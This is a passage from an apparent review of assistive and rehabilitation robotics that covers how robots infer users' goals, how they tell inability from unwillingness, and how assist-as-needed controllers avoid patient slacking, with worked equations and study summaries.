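A user may also want something that is not on the robot's list of goals. Presses of left, right, right could come from someone steering towards a third object in the middle. Bayesian updating hides this problem because the probabilities of the known goals have to add up to 1. If there are only two known goals, and a user's path has a one-in-a-million chance under the first and a one-in-a-billion chance under the second, the robot will assign the first a probability of 99.9%, although neither explains the path well.

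Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address this with a method called CASA. Like Bobu and colleagues' safeguard, it estimates β and treats a low value as a sign of a poor fit, here for each goal separately. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{tk}{2E}$$

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each command. E is the extra cost of the user's path, meaning the cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the cost of the best path from the start. The method then sets the robot's share of control to

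$$\alpha=1-\min(1,\,1/\hat\beta)$$

using the estimate for the most likely goal. Suppose the user has given ten three-dimensional commands, so tk/2 is 15. If the extra cost is 3, the estimate of β is 5 and the robot takes 80% of the control. If the extra cost is 30, the estimate is 0.5 and the user keeps full control. When every known goal has a low estimate, the robot can ask for demonstrations of the new task and add it to the list.

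Eleven people, most with a technical background, tried CASA with a keyboard and a simulated arm. Zurek and colleagues compared it with no assistance and with a blending system that took more control as the arm approached a known goal. When people had to reach a known goal, CASA performed about as well as blending, and both were better than no assistance. In the other two tasks, reaching an unknown goal and pouring from a cup, blending pulled the arm towards a known goal near the intended path, so people had to fight it. CASA led to significantly less effort and error than blending in these tasks, and its results were much like those without assistance.

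Each person then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. After learning from these demonstrations, CASA reduced the effort of reaching the new goal, though it did not make the movement more accurate. It helped more with pouring, the harder task. Participants rated every system poorly on the unknown tasks until CASA had learned them.

The extra cost rises both when the user wants something unknown to the robot and when they have trouble steering. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic user attempting a known task may appear to be doing a new one. Handing back control is the right response for someone who wants the middle object, but it withdraws help from the user with the tremor because they steer badly, which is why they need help. If the robot then asks for demonstrations, it may learn their slips as a new task. The participants had no reported motor impairments, so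 the study did not test this case.

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares a user's commands with their past behaviour. The robot learns a task, such as opening a fridge, from repeated use. It helps when the current movement resembles earlier ones and returns control when it does not. Someone who always steers erratically may therefore still get help. But a user who slept badly might steer differently from usual, and would then lose the robot's help on a day when they needed it more.

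Other arbitration rules limit the damage from a wrong guess without identifying its cause. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) limit how many times the machine may override the user. They tested this with simulated players of two video games. A low limit reduces unwanted interference, but someone whose commands often go wrong could use up the allowed overrides halfway through a task. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) model systems in which a machine proposes an action and a person can approve it first. But someone using a sip-and-puff device would give each approval with another breath, which the machine could also misread.

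### What disabled users did and preferred

People with motor impairments do not always want the help that would make a task easier. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a wheelchair-mounted arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group controlled the arm manually, while the other supervised it as it worked autonomously. Javdani and colleagues note that the groups' completion times were indistinguishable, yet the manual group was significantly more satisfied. Because the times were so close, the result does not show whether people would give up speed to keep control. With ten people split between two groups, individual differences could also have affected the result.

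Autonomy more clearly saves time in feeding. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments. One participant, who had access to a robot arm without autonomous features, estimated that he would take about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. Trials with the feeding robot averaged 1.5 minutes.

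Even the least autonomous version of this robot did all the moving itself. In that version, users chose how it should spear the food, how it should bring the food to their mouth, and when. Other versions automated one of these choices, and the researchers staged errors in some trials. Participants agreed that making all the choices took more effort than full autonomy, but they had no clear preference for automating one of them. On average, they said they would accept errors about 30% of the time in picking up food and 25% of the time in bringing it to the mouth. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings of the versions also did not differ significantly.

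The six participants with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on questions about autonomy than the other four. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. The groups are small, but the difference between them is a reason not to set one level of assistance from the average of all users. The researchers designed the robot so that any choice a user made would work, except in the trials with staged errors. The study therefore could not show how people would feel about making those choices if their own decisions sometimes went wrong.

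A larger study, *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), tested an alternative to ordinary mode switching with 24 wheelchair users recruited at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care. The system suggests useful directions of movement for the current situation, and the user decides whether to follow them. Sixteen people started with head control through smart glasses and eight with a joystick. All 24 moved objects from a shelf to a basket, although most found the system a strain at first.

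When the researchers asked participants how much automation they wanted, the most common answer was the midpoint of the scale, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants valued their independence from technical devices, but generally agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. Many were unsure what the arm would do if they followed a suggestion, and some also wanted the option of manual control. Twelve of those who had started with head control also tried push buttons, and nine preferred the buttons. The study had no comparison with ordinary mode switching or full autonomy, so it shows people could use the system, but not that they performed better with it. The software also had the objects' locations in advance.

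The preference for a middle level matches earlier surveys that Jonnavittula and colleagues cite, in which disabled adults who operated assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to full autonomy or fully manual control. But "shared" can mean a robot that suggests directions, one that pushes towards a guessed goal, or one that corrects breath commands. We cannot tell from a survey answer how much of each a person would accept.

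Users can also choose how much control the robot takes. In a pilot study for *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them, and all 17 settled on a setting. The best setting may change with the user's condition. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, one participant preferred manual control for the independence it gave, but would use the computer when ill or less able to move. A setting this person chose when well would then give too little help, so they would need a way to change it that still worked when their control was at its worst.

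## Can a system tell "cannot" from "does not want to"?

A person reaches across a table, and their hand stops 40 cm away, next to a cup. Another cup stands at 60 cm. They may have wanted the near cup, or wanted the far one and been unable to reach it. If a robot wrongly assumes they wanted the near cup, it will leave the far one out of reach, but if it wrongly assumes they couldn't reach the far one, it may push their arm towards a cup they don't want.

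Suppose the person wants one of the two cups, their longest reach is either 40 or 60 cm, and all four combinations are equally likely. They always move their hand as close as they can to the cup they want.

| Cup they want | Longest reach | Where the hand stops | Where it stops if they want something else at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| near | 60 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
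| far | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| far | 60 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm |

Three of the four combinations put the hand at 40 cm, and in two of those three the person wants the near cup, so the robot should give the near cup a probability of 2/3. Watching a hundred more reaches would not change this, because the three combinations predict the same movement every time. This is an *identification problem*, in which several explanations fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is.

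A separate test of reach can help. Suppose the robot holds out something it knows the person wants, such as their ringing phone, at 60 cm. If they reach it, only one combination of reach and preference remains, and the probability that they wanted the near cup rises to 1. If they can't, the probability falls to 1/2, its value before the robot saw them move, because someone with a short reach stops at 40 cm whichever cup they want.

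### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is a general one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns wishes into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot knows only the behaviour π, meaning the action the person takes in each situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

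$$p(R)=\pi$$

Their first theorem is that every reward function has a planner that makes it fit the person's behavior. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the person's policy, π, whatever the reward is. More observation can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person at the table has no wishes and their arm just moves this way. In another, the person wants exactly the movements they make. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity. If the sensible explanation is that the person wants the far cup and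 does their best to reach it, the opposite is that they want to avoid the cup and do their worst at avoiding it.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image explanation means that simplicity alone cannot identify the sensible one.

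Their paper is about irrationality, but it also applies to physical limits that a robot doesn't know about. Such a robot sees that a person never makes the 60 cm movement, and a planner can encode that as easily as a bias. The robot can still learn what people want, but only if it assumes something about them that it can't learn from their behaviour. The test with the phone worked because the robot assumed that the person wanted the phone and would try to get it.

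A system can predict behaviour accurately and still mistake "cannot" for "does not want to". *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences, points out that two methods can generate the same behaviour while inferring different wishes and constraints. For example, a model that doesn't include a station's lack of a lift may attribute a wheelchair user's route to a dislike of that station.

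### Which assumptions help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, look for assumptions weak enough to be realistic. They start by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out a person who does their worst in every task, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Reddy and colleagues' practice tasks rely on the latter assumption.

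Shah and colleagues then trained a neural network to learn how simulated people plan, including short-sighted or overconfident ones. Using the learned planner led to better inferences about people's wishes than using a wrong assumption about how they plan, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. They conclude that robots will need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

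Both general assumptions are doubtful for people with physical limits. Someone with a short reach is far from optimal if the robot compares them with people who can reach 60 cm. They may also perform perfectly in one task and fail in a similar one that needs an extra 20 cm of reach.

A system could also assume that people improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn a task. It proves that an algorithm can recover the learner's preferences to a guaranteed standard if the learner improves in certain ways, and shows that no such guarantee is possible for others. This assumption suits a novice, whose mistakes fade with practice, better than a person whose reach will stay at 40 cm.

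### Estimating skill and wishes together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, let the robot consider combinations of wishes and skill. It starts with a list of possible wishes θ and a list of possible skill levels τ, then updates the probability of each pair:

$$P(\theta,\tau\mid\Xi)\propto P(\Xi\mid\theta,\tau)\,P(\theta,\tau)$$

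Here Ξ stands for the demonstrations and τ is a *temperature*. Temperature works like the inverse of β, so a higher τ means more random actions.

In simulations, people steered a robot across a grid with preferred roads and areas to avoid, and the robot learned from 20 trips. Regret was about a hundred times higher when the researchers fixed the skill level at a wrong value than when the robot estimated skill and wishes jointly. This comparison favours the joint method, because the researchers always took the wrong value from a different skill group. The joint method's own regret was about six times higher when the person's true wishes and skill were missing from the lists of possibilities than when they were present.

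The method needs a further assumption to separate skill from strength of feeling. Someone who values one route 1 unit more than another and has a τ of 1 takes it 73% of the time, and so does someone who values it 0.5 units more and has a τ of 0.5. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues make the weights in their lists of wishes add up to 1, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly about the task overall, so a skilled person who cares less about it will look clumsy.

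Random error is also a poor model of a short reach. Suppose that skilled people reach for the cup they want 95% of the time and unskilled people 60% of the time, and otherwise reach for the other cup. If the robot considers only these two skill levels and starts with all combinations of skill level and preferred cup equally likely, five reaches to 40 cm make it 99% sure that the person wants the near cup. The correct probability is still 2/3. The robot also becomes about 90% sure that the person is skilled, because they reach for the same cup every time.

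Carreno-Medrano and colleagues applied the method to recordings from an earlier study, in which people marked roads and restricted areas on a warehouse floor plan and then drove a robot through it. They could use recordings from six people, with one trip each. For one person, the method could not distinguish between a skilled driver who didn't care about using the roads and an unskilled driver who didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas.

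Another driver never entered a restricted area, yet the method inferred that avoiding these areas did not matter to them. It concluded that this driver mainly wanted to arrive quickly, although they took the longest route of the six. That may be right, since an unskilled driver in a hurry can take a long route, but the researchers could not check because they did not know what the drivers actually wanted.

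### Muscle signals and corrective force

*Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* describes a wearable robot that helps the user bend their elbow. When the arm leaves the planned path, the controller estimates how much of the deviation comes from the user choosing a new target and how much from a lack of strength. If it mistakes a new target for weakness, it gives unnecessary help. The opposite mistake may lead it to withhold help the user needs.

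The controller treats steady pushing against the robot's path as evidence of a new target. To estimate strength, it measures the activity of the arm muscles with electrodes and compares it with the turning force the arm produces. Suppose it estimates that the user can produce at most 40 newton metres. With the muscles half active, the arm should produce 20. If it produces only 12, this is evidence that the estimate is too high.

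It then divides the credit between the two explanations with a gate, g:

$$g=\frac{E_{\text{target}}+0.5E_0}{E_{\text{target}}+E_{\text{strength}}+E_0}$$

E_target and E_strength measure the evidence for each explanation, and E₀ is a small constant that keeps the gate g near 0.5 when there is little evidence of either. If E_target is 0.6 and E_strength and E₀ are both 0.2, g moves towards 0.7. At 0.7, the controller gives a weight of 0.7 to evidence about the path and 0.3 to evidence about strength.

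Nine healthy participants reached for targets at three heights, with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The controller received no information about either. The average gap between the arm and the controller's path (the tracking error) was 0.017 radians, about one degree, with the gate and 0.041 without it. A standard controller with a fixed path had an error of 0.127.

These errors are weak evidence that the gate works. The difference with and without it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both controllers also adjust their path to follow the arm, so they could keep the gap small without identifying why the arm had moved.

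The values of g are more informative. For the middle target, g averaged 0.49 with no weight, 0.38 with the light weight and 0.40 with the heavy one. With no weight, it rose to 0.57 for the low target and 0.62 for the high one. Each change therefore moved g in the right direction. With the heavy weight, g averaged 0.44 for the low target, only slightly above the 0.40 for the middle target. The researchers never changed the target and the weight at the same time, which would have been a harder test.

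A weight on the wrist makes the task harder but does not make the person weaker, so the researchers also had the same nine people move a cup before and after tiring exercise. Their estimated strength fell by 8 to 11 newton metres and the robot gave slightly more help, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.331 and 0.488).

The method assumes that people who want to move will activate their muscles. That assumption can fail when someone is in pain. *Reduced Maximal Force during Acute Anterior Knee Pain* associates the loss of force in a painful knee with weaker voluntary activation of the muscles. If pain lowers the activation in the earlier example from 50% to 30%, the controller predicts 12 newton metres and measures 12, so it detects no loss of strength. After a stroke, the signal to the muscle may be weak however hard the person tries, and the controller would again detect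 no loss.

Fear might have a similar effect. The knee study cites links between fear of movement and lower force in people with chronic neck and back pain, although it found none in its own healthy participants. The wearable robot sets its scale from three maximal muscle contractions, so a person who holds back during those will later appear to be working harder than they are.

### Testing a person's reach

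*Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tests people's movement directly, designed for workers returning to their jobs after an arm injury. The robot holds out a mug, the person reaches for it, and a motion-capture system records their shoulder and elbow angles when their hand is as close to the mug as it can get. The robot rates the restriction of each joint from 0 (a full healthy range of motion) to 1 (the greatest restriction in its model).

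It estimates these ratings with a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that predict the measurements well. Each of its 50 guesses is a pair of ratings, and a model of the human arm calculates the posture each pair would produce. Suppose two equally weighted guesses predict the same shoulder angle, but elbow angles of 1.0 and 1.9 radians. If the robot measures an elbow angle of 1.1 radians, and the variance is 0.2, as the researchers set it, the weights become 0.83 and 0.17. The test ends when the remaining uncertainty has been low for three handovers in a row, or after 25 handovers.

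In 1,600 simulated cases, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how severe the restrictions were. Only 434 cases finished before the limit of 25. The simulated people moved exactly as the robot's model of the arm predicted for their restrictions, so these results don't show how well the method works for someone who moves differently.

The researchers then tested the robot with one non-disabled man, aged 32, using enacted impairments, which are limitations imposed for the experiment. A harness restricted his elbow in some runs. The robot needed 11 handovers to assess a fully restricted elbow and 22 for a fully restricted shoulder. But it rated his unrestricted elbow as about 0.4 impaired. His shoulder had brought his hand most of the way to the mug, so he barely needed to move his elbow, and the robot mistook this lack of movement for an impairment.

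Better positions for the mug might prevent this error. The robot chose them at random, but Semeraro and colleagues suggest choosing each one for the information it would provide. At the table with the two cups, offering the phone at 40 cm would reveal nothing about the person's reach, while offering it at 60 cm would show whether they could reach that far, if they tried their hardest.

The robot separates ability from wishes by assuming that the person wants the mug, will keep their body still and will reach as far as they can. A sore shoulder, fear of another injury or tiredness after 20 reaches could shorten the movement. Some workers may not want a robot to test them, especially if the result could affect which jobs their employer gives them.

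Suppose one in five people who can reach 60 cm holds back during the test with the phone. If someone has stopped at 40 cm for the cup and the phone, there is still a 9% chance that they can reach further. A robot that assumes full effort puts that chance at zero. Repeating the test won't correct the error if the person holds back every time.

Stroke researchers use separate tests for what people can do and what they actually do. In *Kinect-based assessment of proximal arm non-use after a stroke*, patients reached for a target however they liked, then again while a therapist kept a hand on their breastbone and reminded them not to lean forward. A patient who uses the arm more in the second round can do more with it than they usually do.

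Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task*, let 22 people with weakness on one side choose which arm to reach with, and limited their time so that the choices would be more spontaneous. In *Autonomy support encourages use of more-affected arm post-stroke*, people did everyday things, such as turning the pages of a photo album, without knowing that anyone was assessing their arm use. A home robot that saw only such everyday behaviour could easily underestimate what the weaker arm can do. Testing people secretly at home would raise serious questions of consent.

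### When ability depends on motivation

People with Parkinson's disease often move slowly, and researchers disagree about whether they are unable to move faster or, in some sense, unwilling to. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) discusses an experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues in which seven patients had to complete 20 valid reaches at each combination of distance and speed. All seven managed it, but they needed more attempts than healthy people. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the patients could make the effort but were more sensitive to how much effort a movement took.

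Herz and Brown point out that the patients' speeds may vary by chance around a lower average, so enough attempts will include 20 fast ones. For example, someone who reaches the required speed 80% of the time needs about 25 attempts, and someone who reaches it 40% of the time needs about 50. Those numbers would be the same whether the cause was reluctance or poor control. Very slow movement can also use more energy, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to save energy. Herz and Brown suggest that patients have difficulty switching between holding still and moving. They treat this difficulty as extra effort, which makes "cannot" hard to distinguish from "does not want to".

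Motivation can change what a test measures. In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed*, people with Parkinson's moved 8–9% faster when they faced a possible mild electric shock, and healthy people moved 13–15% faster. A robot that measured either group without the threat would have underestimated how fast they could move.

Varying the reward can help separate the two explanations. Herz and Brown describe a study by Le Bouc and colleagues in which people gripped a device for different amounts of money. Without medication, patients with Parkinson's built up force slowly whatever the reward. This was related to how severe their slowness was, while how strongly they responded to the reward was related to apathy. A robot could use a gentler test, such as comparing how a person reaches for their favourite mug with how they reach for an object they don't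 care about. But this test would not distinguish a person who tries their hardest for both from one who tries equally little for both.

### Asking the person

The robot could also ask which cup the person wanted. Suppose the person answers correctly 90% of the time. If they say "the near one", the probability that they wanted the near cup rises from 67% to 95%. If they say "the far one", that probability falls from 67% to 18%, and the probability that they have a short reach rises from 67% to 91%.

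Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply relying on people's own accounts, because people have blind spots about their biases and can state different values depending on the order of the questions. This is a stronger objection to asking someone what matters most in their life than to asking which cup they want. Answers about ability are less dependable than answers about such simple preferences. People may not know how far they can reach until they try, or may hide a difficulty because they are embarrassed or worried that the robot will take over. If some patients with Parkinson's move slowly because of an unconscious reluctance, they can't report it.

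It therefore makes sense to ask what the person wants and then, if necessary, test what they can do. Once they have said they want the far cup, their next reach tests whether they can get it. Answering may still be hard work for someone who communicates through a sip-and-puff device.

Sometimes the robot can avoid the question by moving both cups to within 40 cm, so that the person can take whichever they prefer regardless of how far they can reach. But the robot then learns nothing about their reach, and someone recovering from an injury loses a chance to practise reaching.

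## Can too much help make a person do less?

Moving a cup closer to a patient in rehabilitation can take away the reaching they need to practise. People who have had a stroke can regain some use of a weak arm by practising with it, and researchers think the practice has to involve their own effort. But someone who cannot lift the arm at all needs help to practise lifting it. *Assist-as-needed* therapy tries to meet both needs by having the therapist or robot give only the force the patient cannot supply.

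*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) gives several reasons to help patients move. Assistance stretches stiff muscles, lets patients feel movements they cannot make alone, and makes activities such as walking safe enough to practise. It also motivates patients, one of whom asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" But guiding a movement changes what the patient has to learn, and it can reduce effort. In one study in the review, people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a stiff robot guided their walking than when therapists helped them by hand.

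*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines *slacking* as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small. People do this without deciding to, so it is not laziness.

Slacking is a problem for a robot that estimates ability from performance. Suppose a patient's arm sags and the robot adds some lifting force. The arm rises, but as the error shrinks, the patient's effort drifts down and the arm starts to sag again. The robot treats this as weakness and adds more force. Eventually it carries the whole arm and underestimates a patient who could have done much of the lifting.

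### A robot that took over the lifting

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, observed this in 11 people at least six months after a stroke. Each wore an air-powered exoskeleton called Pneu-WREX on the weak arm and moved that arm to follow a target on a screen.

The researchers made the robot, Pneu-WREX, soft so that patients could still make errors and learn from them. Lifting a relaxed arm took about 40 newtons, but the robot pushed back with only 109 newtons per metre of error. With that force alone, the arm would have hung 37 cm too low. The controller therefore learned how much extra force to add at each of 120 points in front of the patient. It stored one number per direction at each point, 360 in all, to represent the force the patient was unable to provide there.

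Those 360 numbers are a capability model. The controller adjusted them using the tracking error, the gap between the hand and the target. This error shows only how much force is missing, and the patient may be able to provide some of that force.

In the main test, patients moved the arm back and forth 20 times between two targets at chest height. The robot's lifting force started at zero and gradually rose, even though the patients were trying to do the task themselves. By the last two movements, the robot was carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight, regardless of how severe the impairment was.

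Wolbrecht and colleagues then added a *forgetting term*, which reduces the stored forces near the hand's current position by about 10% a second. The help fades unless new errors build it up again. With this term, patients with milder impairments received less help and did more of the lifting. The tracking error rose but stayed under 2 cm.

In another test, patients relaxed for the first five back-and-forth movements and then joined in. With forgetting, the robot reduced its force once they did, but without forgetting, its force stayed high.

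The forgetting term makes the robot act as though patients can always do slightly more than they have just shown. The researchers limited this small, deliberate overestimate for the sake of people who can do very little. They asked pilot participants to stay limp, raised the forgetting rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target, and then used the highest rate at which it still could.

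### Dividing the weight between person and robot

A simple model shows why forgetting works. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, assume that people adjust their force from one movement to the next much as the robot does. They keep most of their last force and add some in response to error. In simplified form,

$$h_{n+1}=f_H h_n+0.3\,e_n,\qquad r_{n+1}=f_R r_n+0.3\,e_n,\qquad e_n=1-h_n-r_n$$

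Here h and r are the shares of the arm's weight that the person and the robot carry on movement n, and e is the share that neither carries, which makes the arm sag. The retention factors f_H and f_R set how much of their last force the person and the robot keep. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the person retains 0.9 of their force each time, dropping 10%. Their share, h, settles when this loss equals what they add in response to the error, e. Then 0.1h = 0.3e, so h = 3e. If the robot retains 0.8, its share settles at 1.5e. The two shares and the error must add up to 1, so 5.5e = 1 and the error is 18%. The person carries 55% and the robot 27%.

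| Robot's retention factor | Person | Robot | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no robot | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A robot with a retention of 1.0 carries all of its force over to the next movement, so it keeps adding force until there is no error. The person then has no error to respond to, and their share falls to zero. If both start from zero, the person's share peaks at 41% on the third movement, then falls to 19% by the 20th and 5% by the 50th. The error has fallen to about 3% by the 20th movement, so anyone who judged the session by accuracy would think it was going well.

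The model also produces the pattern that Wolbrecht and colleagues found across levels of impairment. Suppose another person can never carry more than 30% of the weight. A robot that retains 0.8 settles at carrying 42% of the weight for this person and 27% for the stronger person. A robot that retains 1.0 ends up carrying all of it for both people.

In the table, the person's share is always three times the error, so a robot can get more effort from them only by letting the error grow. The person works hardest without a robot, but the arm then sags by a quarter of its weight, which may be enough to make a patient miss the target every time and give up. The equations don't include this discouragement.

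Emken and colleagues derive the robot's forgetting from a goal. They ask it to minimise a weighted sum of the squared error and its own squared force on the next movement, and this leads to

$$f_R=\frac{f_H}{1+\lambda K^2}$$

where K is the stiffness of the limb and λ is the penalty on the robot's force. With any penalty above zero, the robot must forget faster than the person does. With f_H at 0.9, a value of 0.125 for λK² gives the 0.8 in the example.

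Emken and colleagues tested the method on ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill. The robot simulated an impairment by pushing each person's left leg upwards as it swung forward, then helped them overcome the push. The help prevented large errors and decreased as people learned. It faded to zero once the researchers made the controller ignore ordinary variation between steps. They describe this as a starting point for designing therapy, but adapting to a push with a healthy nervous system may differ from relearning a movement after a stroke.

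*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013) reviews a study that fitted a similar model to data from nine stroke patients over ten training sessions. Only the least impaired patients showed a significant slacking effect. The severely impaired patients recovered more when they performed better, so a controller that lets errors grow to draw out more effort might work badly for them.

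A designer can also penalise help without modelling how a patient responds to it. *AR3n* (Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas, 2023) used trial and error to train a controller that assists handwriting practice, with one penalty for straying from the line and another for the force the controller used. The second penalty has much the same purpose as a forgetting term. But the controller learned with a simulated patient whose difficulties varied at random, and who never tried less hard because help was available.

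### When effort drops for another reason

Patients may also do less because they are distracted. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, used Pneu-WREX, with its forgetting term, to help people follow a target with a left arm weakened by a stroke. In some rounds, participants also had to click a mouse with the other hand when certain symbols appeared in the corners of the screen.

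The researchers analysed data from 13 of these patients. The patients carried about half the weight of the arm without the distraction but only about a quarter with it, and the robot carried the rest. Their vertical tracking error also doubled with the distraction. The robot took up the extra weight even though the patients had not become any weaker between rounds. A forgetting term can reduce help that a patient no longer needs, but it works the same way whatever makes the arm sag.

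Secoli and colleagues then added beeps that sped up as the error grew. Effort and error returned almost to their original levels, and people responded to the symbols about as well as before (63% correct, compared with 65%). The patients could evidently lift more of the arm's weight while distracted, but they needed a clearer signal that the arm was sagging. A controller that measured muscle activity, like the elbow robot that tries to distinguish a new target from a lack of strength, might also have detected the drop in effort.

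Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*, describe a controller that tracks participation separately from assistance. It combines two forces to move the device:

$$F=A\,F_{\text{robot}}+B\,F_{\text{person}}$$

F_robot is the force pulling the hand towards the target, and F_person is the measured force of the person's push. The controller multiplies F_robot by A and F_person by B, setting each factor separately between 0 and 1. The *participation ratio* is the person's part, B × F_person, divided by the sum of both parts, counting only force along the path. If the robot's part is 6 newtons and the person's is 2, the ratio is 0.25.

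One healthy participant followed a target around a circle and, as instructed, contributed too little effort, then an appropriate amount, then too much. The participation ratio rose from 0.103 to 0.879 and then to 1.000. The robot's share of the work fell, and at the highest level the robot resisted the movement overall. These figures reflect more than the participant's effort, because the controller also raised B from 0.35 to nearly 1 between the first two levels.

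Kim and colleagues then compared their controller with one that responds only to error and another based on Wolbrecht and colleagues' forgetting term. All three received the same computer-generated push, which imitated a person's. For ten of the 30 seconds, the push dropped to 45% of what the task required.

| Controller | Participation ratio | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.595 | 32 mm |
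| Forgetting term | 0.535 | 22 mm |
| Separate participation | 0.282 | 32 mm |

A lower ratio here means that the controller gave the push less weight and the robot's force more, not that anyone did less, since the push was identical. Kim and colleagues consider this an improvement because the drop in effort shows up in the controller's settings. The other two controllers compensate for the drop, which keeps the error small and hides the change. Part of the difference comes from how they calculate the ratio, because the other two controllers always count the push in full.

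This comparison cannot show whether the new controller prevents slacking, because a synthesized push does not change in response to help. When the push weakened, the controller also raised A, so a real patient who was slacking might get more help and slack further. The controller's record of participation might be more useful if a drop triggered beeps or alerted a therapist.

Another option is to give help that cannot replace effort. In Leconte and Ronsse's (2016) *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two stroke patients drew circles with a robot that could help with smoothness, speed or size. The robot mostly helped with smoothness, by pulling the hand towards a smoothed version of the patient's own movement. This help speeds the hand up as much as it slows it down, so on average it does none of the work of moving the arm. They report no slacking, although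 two patients are too few to establish that.

### Does less effort mean less recovery?

The studies so far measured effort during a session, but therapy is supposed to improve what people can do afterwards. The *slacking hypothesis* is that a robot which encourages people to do less could also reduce their recovery. Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no clinical trial had tested this directly.

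A direct test would give two groups the same robot and exercises but different forgetting rates. *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance* (Wolbrecht, Chan and Le, 2007) announced plans for such a trial with 30 patients. The research group's Pneu-WREX trial, published five years later, made a different comparison.

*Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training* (Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues, 2012) describes that trial, in which researchers randomly assigned people with long-standing arm weakness after a stroke to train with the robot or do conventional exercises at a table. Both groups had 24 one-hour sessions, and the researchers analysed results from 26 people. On a 66-point scale of arm movement, the robot group improved by 3.0 points on average and the table group by 0.9. The difference was not statistically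 significant (p = 0.07), even on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the robot's favour. The robot group also improved in grip strength and in moving blocks by hand, but had lost these gains three months later.

Even if the robot group had clearly recovered more, the forgetting term might not have been the reason. The robot group reached in three dimensions against gravity and played games that simulated shopping or driving, while the other group did many of its exercises with the arm resting on a table. Any of these differences could have affected recovery.

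The evidence that excess help does harm comes mainly from trials in which a robot did much of the moving. Reinkensmeyer wrote in 2026 that he knew of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than a comparison therapy. One tested an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs during treadmill walking, and took no specific steps to keep patients from slacking. In the other, the group that did worse stayed passive while a robot moved their wrists. Casadio and colleagues describe a similar comparison, in which passive patients recovered less than patients whose own muscle signals drove the robot.

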